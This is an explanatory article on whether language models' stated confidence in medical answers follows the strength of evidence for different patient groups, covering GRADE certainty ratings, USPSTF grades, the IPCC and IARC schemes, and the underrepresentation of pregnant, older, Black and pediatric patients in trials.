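# Does a language model's confidence follow the strength of the scientific evidence, for every group of people?

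## What would it mean for a model's confidence to follow the evidence?

Patients and clinicians now put medical questions to large language models, programs that learn from text to write answers. The research behind those answers is uneven. Researchers have tested some treatments on tens of thousands of people and others on a few dozen, and many trials have left out pregnant women, the very old or people with several illnesses at once. A model can sound equally confident about all these treatments and patients. Evidence tracking is the degree to which a model's confidence rises and falls with the strength of the published evidence. A model could do this well for the most studied patients and badly for everyone else, so evidence tracking has to be assessed separately for each group.

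### One drug, three groups of patients

Suppose a company sells a new drug to prevent strokes. It ran large trials with 40,000 adults aged 45 to 65. Out of every 1,000 people who took a dummy pill, 40 had a stroke within five years; out of every 1,000 who took the drug, 30 did. One small trial enrolled 200 people over 80 and gave half of them the drug. Of the 100 who took the drug, 9 had a stroke, compared with 12 of the 100 who took the dummy pill. No trial has enrolled pregnant women.

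Suppose three people ask a model whether the same drug lowers their risk of a stroke. One is 55, one is 84 and one is pregnant.

The model should tell the 55-year-old plainly that the answer is yes and give the size of the benefit, which is about 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 people over five years. A hedged answer such as "it may help some people" would understate what the trials found.

The 84-year-old should hear that the drug may lower the risk. Only one small trial enrolled people of that age, and a difference of three strokes could easily be chance. The trials in middle-aged adults are still relevant because they tested the same drug on the same disease. But they are weaker evidence for an 84-year-old, because an older body may respond differently and side effects may matter more.

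No trial has tested the drug in pregnancy, so there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it would help the pregnant woman or harm her baby. A good answer states this firmly.

These answers differ mostly in small words, which medical researchers have tried to standardise. GRADE is the most widely used system for rating how far a body of medical research can be trusted. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) gives model sentences for people who summarise research. A treatment "reduces" strokes when the evidence is strong, "probably" or "likely" reduces them when it is a step weaker, and "may" reduce them when it is weaker again. For the weakest evidence, the recommended wording is "the evidence is very uncertain".

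### Correctness, evidence, effect and advice

An answer about a treatment combines four things that readers and people who test models easily confuse: whether the answer is correct, how strong the evidence for it is, how large the treatment's effect is, and how firmly a guideline recommends the treatment. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

A claim can be correct even when the evidence for it is weak. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it, using the example of a coin that someone flips and covers. The chance of heads is one half. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, so the grounds for saying "one half" are themselves uncertain. Calling heads correctly doesn't show that the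 coin was fair.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a real example of evidence that differs by age. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advises American clinicians on preventive care. Its *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) recommends statins for many people aged 40 to 75 who have never had heart disease or a stroke. For people aged 76 and over, it rates the evidence as insufficient to recommend for or against the drugs. In most of the trials, the participants' average age was in the fifties or sixties. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported the results of STAREE, a trial of the statin atorvastatin in people aged 70 or older without known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. Those who took the drug had 30% fewer major cardiovascular events than those on placebo.

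Suppose that in 2023 a model told a healthy 80-year-old, without any hedging, that a statin would cut the risk of a heart attack or stroke. The new trial, STAREE, suggests that the answer was right, but the evidence in 2023 was too weak to justify that confidence. The answer would pass a test of accuracy but should fail a test of evidence tracking. STAREE also found no significant gain in disability-free survival, so even for one drug and one age group, the right level of confidence depends on which outcome the person asks about.

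The size of an effect is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it. In the invented example, the drug cut strokes by a quarter in both age groups. Older people have more strokes to begin with, so the small trial's result works out at 30 fewer strokes per 1,000 people, three times the benefit in middle age. A model that sounds more confident when the effect is larger will therefore sound surest about older people, for whom the evidence is weaker. Santesso and colleagues give a real example, a review of programmes that waived fees for cataract surgery. The estimate was that nearly twice as many people had the operation, but the evidence was weak. A reader who hears only about the increase will take it as established.

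People can also mistake strong evidence for a large risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies both processed meat and cigarettes as "carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the agency does this because it judges the evidence equally strong for both, and that the label doesn't indicate how large either risk is.

Strong evidence can also show that a treatment does not work. If the large trials had counted 40 strokes per 1,000 in both groups, a model should be about as sure that the drug fails in middle-aged adults as it should now be that the drug works. The phrase "no evidence that it works" is ambiguous because people use it both for treatments that failed a thorough test and for treatments that nobody has tested. The small trial in people over 80 fits neither description. Its result is compatible with anything from 11 or 12 fewer strokes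 per 100 people to 5 or 6 more. A careless reader might report this as "no effect", which Santesso and colleagues warn against. Under their approach, a writer describes the effect given by the best estimate and uses more tentative wording when the evidence is weaker, which here gives "may reduce".

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* treats rating evidence and grading recommendations as separate processes. A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence is strong, or strong when the evidence is weak. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all people would choose the treatment, while a weak one implies that informed people would differ. If the invented drug gave one user in five a permanent cough, a panel could be certain that it prevents strokes and still recommend it only weakly, because many people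 would rather run a small risk of stroke than cough for years.

The USPSTF statin guideline also gives different advice for two groups with the same certainty of benefit. USPSTF has moderate certainty about the benefit both for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10% and for people just below that threshold. The benefit is smaller for the lower-risk group, so USPSTF recommends that clinicians prescribe a statin to the higher-risk group and offer it selectively to the lower-risk group.

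Weak evidence usually leads to weak recommendations. According to Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty. Exceptions occur most often when a patient's life is at stake, a pattern that *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports in a set of national guidelines. A poorly tested treatment can be an easy choice when the alternative is death. A model that bases its tone on the words "we recommend" will therefore sometimes sound sure about an effect that the panel doubted.

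### What the terms mean

Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in a model's written answer, as a number ("90% confident"), a label ("high confidence") or wording ("probably"). The term implies nothing about whether the model has anything like a feeling of doubt.

Confidence is always confidence in a particular claim. For the pregnant woman, a model should have little confidence that the drug lowers the risk of stroke, but it can reasonably be 95% confident that the evidence is insufficient to tell. If it is also 95% confident that the drug lowers the risk for the 55-year-old, someone who compared only the numbers would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to account for the difference between the two patients. A fair comparison must keep the claim the same and change only the group.

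Certainty of evidence is how far readers can trust a body of studies to show the true effect, and GRADE rates it high, moderate, low or very low. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* sets out the GRADE Working Group's more exact definition, which is confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. The same evidence can therefore justify different levels of confidence that a drug works and that it works well. The large trials of the invented drug would justify high certainty that it prevents at least one stroke per 1,000 middle-aged adults, but much less certainty that it prevents at least nine, because the best estimate of ten could easily be off by a few.

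A subgroup is a part of the population that shares an age range, sex, pregnancy, ethnicity, illness or place. People belong to many subgroups at once. An 84-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three, and there may be decent evidence for each but none for the combination.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But a model can be perfectly calibrated overall even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of the three groups, always with 70% confidence, and gets 90 right for the middle-aged, 70 for the over-80s and 50 for pregnant women. It is right on 210 of the 300 answers, or 70%, so its calibration over the whole set is perfect, although its confidence is the same for every group.

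Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove a general version of this point. A model that always reports its average success rate on a problem, regardless of how much information it has, can be perfectly calibrated while missing all the variation in how likely it is to be right. They therefore also require that when a change in the evidence makes a correct answer more or less likely, confidence changes by the same amount. By "evidence" they mean the information given to the model, such as a patient's history or scan results, and not the published literature. The same reasoning applies to published evidence, but their standard can't be applied to it as directly.

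There are two reasons for that. GRADE's levels are ordered categories, not probabilities, so there is no rule for whether "low" should mean 40% or 55%. Measuring calibration also requires known answers, which are missing where the evidence is weakest. For example, a model can't be scored on whether the invented drug prevents strokes in pregnancy, because the answer is unknown.

Evidence tracking is a more modest standard that requires only that a model be more confident in the same claim where the certainty of the evidence is higher. A model could reasonably put 75% on the drug working in people over 80, based largely on the trials in younger adults, as long as its confidence for the 55-year-old is clearly higher.

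### Two ways to fail

The simpler failure is confidence that stays the same when the evidence weakens. Asked about the three patients, the model writes "this drug lowers your risk of stroke" three times, or attaches 90% to that claim each time. It applies a finding about middle-aged adults to everyone. Constant hedging has the same problem. If every answer ends with a reminder that individual results vary, the 84-year-old cannot tell that in this case the doubt is real.

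The other failure is when a model's confidence changes with the patient's identity even though the evidence is the same. The USPSTF found that the relative benefit of statins did not appear to differ between men and women. If a model endorses a statin firmly for a 55-year-old man but tentatively for a 55-year-old woman with the same risk of heart disease, the research on benefit does not explain the difference.

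The two failures can be hard to tell apart because a patient's identity sometimes does change the evidence. If a model turns cautious whenever the word "pregnant" appears, its caution would look appropriate for the stroke drug. But it would be just as cautious about a medicine that large trials have tested in pregnant women with clear results, which would show that it was responding to the word and not the evidence. A developer who fixed flat confidence by teaching a model to hedge at every mention of pregnancy or old age would be training it to make this second mistake. To detect it, a tester needs questions on which the usually less-studied group has the stronger evidence.

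### Why it matters to someone who cannot check

Thin evidence is common in medicine. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) cites an estimate that in some specialties high-quality evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily medical decisions, and notes that trials frequently exclude patients with complex combinations of illnesses. Clinicians could look up the trials and see who took part, but they rarely have time between appointments, and most patients would not know where to begin. For both, the wording of a model's answer may be the only sign of how much research supports it.

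This is why a wrong answer does more damage when it sounds certain. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, notes that a wrong answer may still leave room to gather more information or ask a human reviewer if it signals uncertainty, and that unwarranted certainty is particularly risky. The 84-year-old who reads "may" has a reason to ask a doctor about side effects before starting the drug. Misplaced doubt can also do harm. A pregnant woman might stop taking her medicine because a model hedged, even though the medicine has passed large trials in pregnancy, and she is no better able to check the model's answer than the 84-year-old is.

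## How is the strength of scientific evidence graded?

Someone has to rate the evidence before anyone can judge whether a model should have told the 84-year-old that a drug "reduces" strokes or only that it "may". In medicine, this is mostly the job of people who write systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on one question using a method fixed in advance. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues examined 1,023 systematic reviews published over 11 years in the highest-impact medical journals and found that only 346 rated the certainty of the evidence. About nine in ten of those used a rating system called GRADE. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, expects its reviews to include a GRADE rating for every important outcome.

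Evidence is rated separately for each outcome of a treatment, not for the treatment as a whole. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. There is high certainty that the stockings prevent blood clots without symptoms, moderate certainty that they prevent clots in surface veins, and low certainty that they reduce swelling, partly because nobody had validated the scale for measuring it. A tester who asked a model "do flight stockings work?" would have three ratings to compare the answer with.

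### How raters reach a level

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, starts at low, because the two groups may have differed from the outset. Some raters use a newer checklist, ROBINS-I, that covers this problem directly. They start observational studies at high too, but generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings the rating down to low.

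Raters then look for five problems. Each can lower the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious, but the rating cannot fall below "very low".

The first problem is risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies. For example, doctors may have been able to predict which treatment the next patient would get, or the researchers may have lost track of many participants. The same flaw can affect one outcome and not another. An assessor who knows which patients took the drug may rate their pain as milder than it is, but will not misjudge whether they died.

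Inconsistency means that the studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why. If the results vary because the treatment works differently in two kinds of patient, reviewers can report the two groups separately without lowering the rating.

Indirectness means that the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question. It is the problem most relevant to subgroups. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) states that a difference in age, ethnicity or other illnesses typically does not justify a lower rating, because a treatment's relative effect (the proportion by which it changes a risk) seldom differs between such groups. If a drug cuts strokes by a quarter at age 55, raters would by default expect it to do the same at 84. That expectation is less secure where almost all the evidence comes from younger people, because raters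 have no data to check it and must reason from biology or similar diseases. A guideline on pancreatitis in children, for example, relied on evidence from adults, which it described as limited, because there was so little research on antibiotics in children.

A group's absence from the trials is therefore not enough to determine how far certainty should fall. A model that was almost as confident for the 84-year-old as for the 55-year-old might have ignored the patient's age, or its answer might match GRADE's default. To tell which, a tester needs a rating made for the older patient's age group.

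Evidence is imprecise when there is too little data. Reviewers report a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, and lower the rating if that range crosses the threshold they care about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rating depends on the threshold. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers will not lower the rating if they ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths, or at least 5 per 1,000, because the whole interval is above both thresholds. They will lower it if they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 per 1,000.

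Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are never published. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Raters rarely have such a register, so they often have to guess whether studies are missing. They suspect publication bias when all the trials are small and the manufacturer paid for them.

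Raters can also move observational evidence up. If a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole effect, and raters may add a level. For a fivefold change they may add two. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about four and a half times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which would be enough to add one level. A second reason to move evidence up is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Schünemann and colleagues list a third reason, which is that the effect appeared even though every plausible bias would have hidden it.

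### A rating from start to finish

Antibiotics can give children diarrhoea, and probiotics (live microbes taken as a supplement) might prevent it. Schünemann and colleagues reproduce the ratings from a review that considered children under and over five separately.

The evidence for the younger children came from seven trials with 1,474 participants, so its rating started at high. Diarrhoea affected 22.3% of the children without probiotics and about 9% of those with them. The reviewers lowered the rating one level for risk of bias because the trials had lost track of many children, who may have fared differently from the rest. The interval ran from 10 to 16 fewer cases per 100 children. Since even 10 fewer would be a clear benefit, the reviewers did not lower the rating for imprecision. They also found no reason to lower it for inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias. This left the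 evidence at moderate certainty, and the summary states that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea.

Four trials with 624 participants covered the older children. Diarrhoea fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the confidence interval ranged from about 5 fewer cases per 100 children to 2 more. The reviewers lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level for missing data on some children and by another for imprecision. This left the certainty low, so they used the word "may" when reporting the result.

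The gap between the age groups' ratings is a fragile basis for testing a model. Later trials often fail to confirm very large effects found in small bodies of evidence. Guyatt and colleagues therefore advise raters to make an extra check when a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 40%, which is whether the trials together enrolled as many people as one properly planned trial would need. Probiotics cut the younger children's risk by 59%. By the usual formula, a trial designed to detect a 25% cut from a starting risk of 22.3% would need nearly 1,600 children, slightly more than the seven trials enrolled. A rater who applied this check could lower the younger group's rating to low as well, which would make the two ratings the same.

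### From evidence to advice

To advise parents on what to do, a panel would have to consider more than the certainty of the evidence. Guyatt lists the main considerations as the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary. As with the stroke drug that caused a cough, nobody can infer the certainty of the evidence from the advice alone, because the advice also depends on these other considerations.

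For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that antibody drugs for covid-19 reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variants then became dominant, and in laboratory tests the drugs neutralised them far less well. Guyatt and colleagues report that the WHO panel had no trials in patients with the new variants and judged the earlier trials to be very indirect evidence, but still made a strong recommendation against the drugs.

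### Letters, climate confidence and cancer groups

The USPSTF combines certainty and size of benefit in a single letter. "Net benefit" here means the benefits minus the harms.

| Grade | Position | What the USPSTF has concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends the service | High certainty of substantial net benefit |
| B | Recommends the service | High certainty of moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of moderate to substantial net benefit |
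| C | Recommends offering it selectively, by professional judgement and patient preference | At least moderate certainty of small net benefit |
| D | Recommends against the service | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of harms that outweigh the benefits |
| I | Makes no recommendation | Insufficient evidence to weigh benefits against harms |

Grades D and I are easy to confuse because neither supports routine use of the service. Grade D requires at least moderate certainty, as B and C do. Any service with low certainty gets an I, no matter how large its benefit looks.

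A drop from A to C does not have to mean weaker evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, the USPSTF grades colorectal cancer screening B for people aged 45 to 49, A for those aged 50 to 75 and C for those over 75. The C means that the USPSTF is at least moderately certain that screening at that age has a small benefit. Statins for people over 75 without heart disease have an I, which means that the USPSTF cannot judge their benefit. A model that gave vaguer answers whenever the person was older would be wrong about screening, where it should state firmly that the benefit is small.

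The USPSTF also tries to avoid giving a subgroup its own I statement (insufficient evidence) when it has graded the service for the whole population and has no strong reason to think the subgroup differs. As with indirectness in GRADE, a shortage of data on a group does not automatically lower that group's rating.

Climate scientists can't run randomised trials on the whole planet, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their research, uses a different scheme. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest where several independent lines of good evidence agree. Between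 the extremes, the authors use their judgement, so "medium confidence" may mean that a few studies agree or that many studies disagree.

The IPCC expresses probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. In GRADE's wording, "likely" indicates moderate certainty, without a number. Anyone scoring a model's choice of words has to know which convention applies.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances and exposures into Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) and Group 3 (not classifiable). It draws on studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals and research into how a substance acts on cells. The evidence generally weakens from Group 1 to Group 2B, but different kinds of evidence can put substances in the same group. Under rules that IARC revised in 2019, it can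 place a substance in Group 2B if there is limited evidence in people, or if there is sufficient evidence in animals but no adequate evidence in people.

Group 3 does not fit on the ladder because it contains both chemicals that hardly anyone has studied and coffee, which IARC placed there in 2016 after reviewing more than 1,000 studies. Those studies suggested that coffee does not cause several cancers, including pancreatic cancer. IARC used to have a Group 4 for things that are probably not carcinogenic, but abolished it after placing only one chemical there. A tester who treated Group 3 as the weakest evidence would penalise a model for stating firmly that coffee does not cause pancreatic cancer.

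### More studies, weaker evidence

A tester can't count studies instead of grading them. The quantity of evidence is the number of trials, participants or events, such as strokes or deaths. Its quality depends on how well the studies were designed and how closely they fit the question. Reviewers using GRADE consider quantity when they judge imprecision, but they look at the number of participants and events. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers not to give the number of studies as a reason for imprecision. The number of events matters because even a trial of 5,000 people provides very little information about a drug's effect on deaths if only three of them die.

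A set of observational studies of 38 million patients found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in private not-for-profit ones. This evidence started with a low rating. Raters might raise it to moderate because the likely biases would all have made the for-profit hospitals look better, as their patients were probably less ill and better insured. The evidence on flight stockings and symptomless clots, from nine trials with 2,637 travellers, was rated high.

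Having many randomised trials also doesn't guarantee strong evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of 15 trials, with 1,976 participants, of programmes to get young children to eat more vegetables. Ten of the trials had a high risk of bias and dominated the result, so the reviewers lowered their rating of the evidence.

Reviewers can avoid lowering a rating by excluding weak trials. Nine trials measured whether corticosteroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia. Six weak trials, with 359 patients in total, suggested that the drugs shortened stays by more than four days, while three sound trials, with 1,288 patients, suggested one day. The reviewers relied on the three sound trials and did not lower the rating for risk of bias.

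Occasionally a single study with no comparison group is enough for high certainty. A database study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Because the bowel almost never perforates spontaneously in a given month, the study gives high certainty about this harm of colonoscopy.

### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Trained people often disagree when they grade the same evidence. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced researchers independently rate the evidence in three systematic reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, where they could not calculate kappa, the raters agreed 58% of the time.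 Raters agreed poorly about precision in all three reviews, with kappas of about 0.2, because reviewers seldom decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest grade, as some thought that any evidence, even one study, deserved at least "low".

That study is old, and later studies found somewhat better agreement. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, had researchers grade 160 bodies of evidence twice and reported an agreement of 0.56. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) found moderate to substantial agreement for network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, although the median time to rate one network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes. Dorneles, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of an online course on agreement rates*, found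 that Brazilian researchers agreed more with one another and with a standard answer after an eight-week course. When someone tests a model, a difference of one level between two groups may therefore reflect who did the rating, while a difference between high and very low is much less likely to.

A rating should also help predict which findings will change. Gartlehner and colleagues checked whether the estimates in their 160 cases held as new studies came in, and compared the results with what people who write and use reviews had expected of each grade. Findings with high ratings held up less often than expected, and many of the low ratings looked too strict. The grades barely separated stable findings from unstable ones, scoring between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

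This is weaker support for GRADE than its wide use might suggest, but it doesn't settle whether the ratings were correct. Only 17 of the 160 cases had a high rating, and the raters used a US agency's version of the system. An estimate can also change a lot without crossing the threshold that matters. For example, a drug that turns out to prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 instead of 29 still saves lives.

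Some of the instability comes from raters who are too generous. Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues, in *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, cite earlier research in which 20% of findings with high ratings changed substantially. They re-examined 100 outcomes that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. In 38 of them, the data were sparse enough to raise the risk of a chance finding, and about three quarters of those should not have been rated high under the existing guidance. The problem was far more common for harms (47%) than for benefits (12%). A tester who wants solid examples of high certainty would do better to pick benefits and check the number of events before trusting the rating.

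Such examples are scarce. Starck and Boutron (2025), in *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, collected 59,979 ratings from 6,346 Cochrane reviews published between 2010 and 2025. Only 7% were high, while 24% were moderate, 37% low and 33% very low. The ratings did not improve over time. These are preliminary figures from a conference abstract. Starck and Boutron extracted the ratings with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and were still checking the results. The figures also cover only the questions that Cochrane reviewers choose to study. Those questions leave out some of the best-established treatments in medicine, such as insulin in a diabetic emergency, because nobody runs trials to find out whether they help.

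Even so, the imbalance can make a test misleading if it draws its questions at random from Cochrane reviews. A model that answered every question with "may" or "very uncertain" would sound suitably cautious on about 70% of them, without responding to the evidence.

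## For which people is the evidence thin?

A certainty rating normally covers everyone included in a review's question. It can be high even if the trials enrolled very few people from some groups. Researchers find these groups by comparing trial participants with the people who have the disease.

### Counting who takes part

A common measure is the enrolment incidence ratio, which is a group's share of trial participants divided by its share of new cases of the disease. A ratio of 1 means the group is proportionally represented, and a lower ratio means it is underrepresented. Suppose 13% of people newly diagnosed with a cancer are Black, and a trial of 500 people includes 17 Black participants, or 3.4%. The ratio is 3.4 divided by 13, or 0.26. With proportional enrolment, the trial would have included 65 Black participants.

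*Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) also found an average ratio of 0.26 for Black patients, across 329 trials that supported US approvals of cancer drugs between 2018 and 2024. The trials had more than 164,000 participants. The ratio was 0.50 for Hispanic patients, 0.83 for women and 0.86 for people aged 65 and over. Women's share rose slightly over the period, but there was no clear improvement for the other three groups.

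The figure for Black patients partly reflects where the trials took place. Cheng and colleagues used US diagnoses as the benchmark, but many of the trials also recruited in other countries. When they compared only Black and White patients, the ratio rose to 0.37, which is still very low.

A low ratio doesn't always mean there is little evidence about a group. A trial of 20,000 people with a ratio of 0.26 would include 680 Black participants, ten times as many as a representative trial of 500. Older people were underrepresented in the cancer trials, but they still made up 31% to 53% of participants, depending on the year. A typical 500-person trial would have included at least 150 older people and fewer than 20 Black participants.

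### Pregnancy and breastfeeding

Pregnant women are missing from almost all drug trials. *Fewer than 1% of United States clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants* (Bilinski and Emanuel, 2025) examined 44,160 randomised trials open to women aged 18 to 45. Only 362 (0.8%) included pregnant participants. Three quarters explicitly excluded them, and the rest did not mention pregnancy.

Most of those 362 trials were about childbirth, premature labour or complications of pregnancy. Only 19 tested treatments for chronic conditions such as asthma or depression, which many women already have when they become pregnant. Of the 362 trials, 94% enrolled only pregnant people, so they could not directly compare a treatment's effect in pregnancy with its effect at other times.

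Few trials elsewhere include pregnant or breastfeeding women either. Manfrin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions*, found that 1.1% of the trials submitted to the UK medicines regulator were planned to include pregnant women and 0.6% breastfeeding women. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Registered Clinical Trials Comprising Pregnant Women in China*, found that 0.46% of trials registered there involved pregnant women. *Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption* cites a 2018 count of 1,408 medicines in the LactMed database, of which 54% had no safety data for breastfeeding and only 2% had sound evidence.

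Guidelines also rely on trials with these exclusions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *External validity limitations of randomized trials cited in adult critical care*, checked the trials behind 33 intensive-care guidelines. Of the 1,231 trial citations, 29.5% were to trials that excluded pregnant people, and 14.2% were to trials that excluded people with poor kidney function. Both groups are common among the patients these guidelines are for. Infections are an important cause of critical illness in pregnancy, and many intensive-care patients have damaged kidneys.

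Some trials exclude people to protect them from a treatment with known dangers. In *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine*, Heirali, Heybati and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 recent trials from five leading journals and found that 57 excluded pregnant patients. They judged the exclusion strongly justified in 19 of the 57, potentially justified in another 19 and poorly justified in the other 19.

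*Bridging disciplinary siloes* (Shankar, Hazfiarini and colleagues, 2026) traces the exclusion of pregnant women partly to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and after which regulators classed pregnant women as "vulnerable". In 2016, international ethics guidance stopped classing all pregnant women this way, but the exclusion has continued. Drug regulators are now drafting a joint guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding people. The final version is not due until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

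### Children, older people, rare diseases and poorer countries

The US Food and Drug Administration can require companies to test some new drugs in children, but the results often arrive late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 166 such drugs. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92% of the required studies but had finished only 59.5%. Drug labels took an average of 5.7 years to change when a study supported use in children, and 8.3 years when a study found that the drug was unsafe for children or did not help them. Doctors can't always wait that long, and *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* cites an estimate that 46% of children in hospital receive prescriptions outside a drug's approved uses.

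Among older people, the evidence is thinnest for the very old and the frail. *Examining equity-related eligibility criteria in clinical trials supporting 2022 US drug approvals* (Sliwinski, Miller and Fernandez Lynch, 2025) reports that only 7% of 56 trials excluded everyone over 65, but about 20% excluded people aged 80 and over. In the UK, two thirds of the trials that Manfrin and colleagues counted were open to people aged 65 or over. The regulator's database has no information on frailty, so a fit 66-year-old and a frail 90-year-old look the same in it.

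Companies test drugs for rare diseases on far fewer people than other drugs because there are few patients to recruit. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) looked at medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. A median of 333 people had taken a rare-disease medicine before its approval, compared with 1,787 for other medicines. Many studies of rare-disease drugs also lack a comparison group. *Can We Trust PAICs in Rare Diseases?* reports that 85% of the main trials behind US approvals of drugs for ultra-rare cancers had none.

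People in low-income countries are also rarely included in research on common diseases. Only one of the 75 intensive-care trials that Heirali and colleagues reviewed enrolled patients in a low-income country. One reason is a lack of funding. Major international funders awarded 0.2% of their health research grants to low-income countries, according to WHO's *Global Observatory on Health R&D*.

### Three kinds of gap

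"There is little evidence for this group" can describe three different situations, and each one justifies a different answer.

Sometimes nobody in the group took part in the studies. This is true for the pregnant woman who asks about the invented stroke drug, so anything a model tells her about the drug's effect comes from evidence about other people.

In other cases, people from the group took part but the researchers did not report their results separately. *Inclusion of women susceptible to and becoming pregnant in preregistration clinical trials* (2020) cites an analysis of trials in nine major medical journals, in which 64% of the trials gave no results by sex. Researchers often don't even report how many members of a group took part. Cheng and colleagues found that only 52% of reports on the cancer trials gave figures on Hispanic ethnicity, and 49% of the trials in adults gave figures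 on people over 65.

UK maternity research has the same problem, even though Black and Asian women there are more likely than White women to die around childbirth. *Recruitment, retention and reporting of ethnic representativeness in maternity trials* (Lovell, Wicks and colleagues, 2025) found that 57 of 67 papers on trial results reported the participants' ethnicity, but only 32 discussed whether the participants were representative. Eight of 96 trial plans included a strategy for recruiting women from ethnic minorities.

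An overall result is weak evidence about a small group within it. Suppose 4% of the 40,000 people in the stroke drug's large trials were Black. If the drug did nothing for them and prevented 10 strokes per 1,000 in everyone else, the overall benefit would be 9.6 per 1,000, too close to 10 for anyone to notice the difference. This gap in the evidence is the easiest to close, because the researchers already have the data and only need to publish them.

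The last possibility is that the researchers reported the group's results, but too few of its members took part to make them precise. In the stroke drug's trials, the overall benefit of 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14. Even if the 1,600 Black participants showed the same benefit, their interval would run from 28 fewer strokes per 1,000 to 8 more. Trials in children are often small. In *Characteristics of pediatric interventional drug trials registered between 2015 and 2024*, 67.5% of 2,928 trials had 100 participants or fewer.

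### Should less data always mean less confidence?

A doctor who saw only the results from the 1,600 Black participants would be unsure whether the stroke drug helps Black patients at all. But the other 38,400 people took the same drug for the same disease, and ignoring them would discard most of the trials' evidence. How much less confident a model should be about Black patients depends on how well results from one group apply to another.

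The main argument for applying results from one group to another is that a treatment usually works through a mechanism that people share. An antibiotic, for example, acts on bacteria, which are much the same in children as in adults. *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* argues that regulators need not demand full trials in every age group for relatively safe antibiotics that have good data in adults. Such demands delay approval for children, which in the US came up to 7.5 years after approval for adults for new injectable antibiotics.

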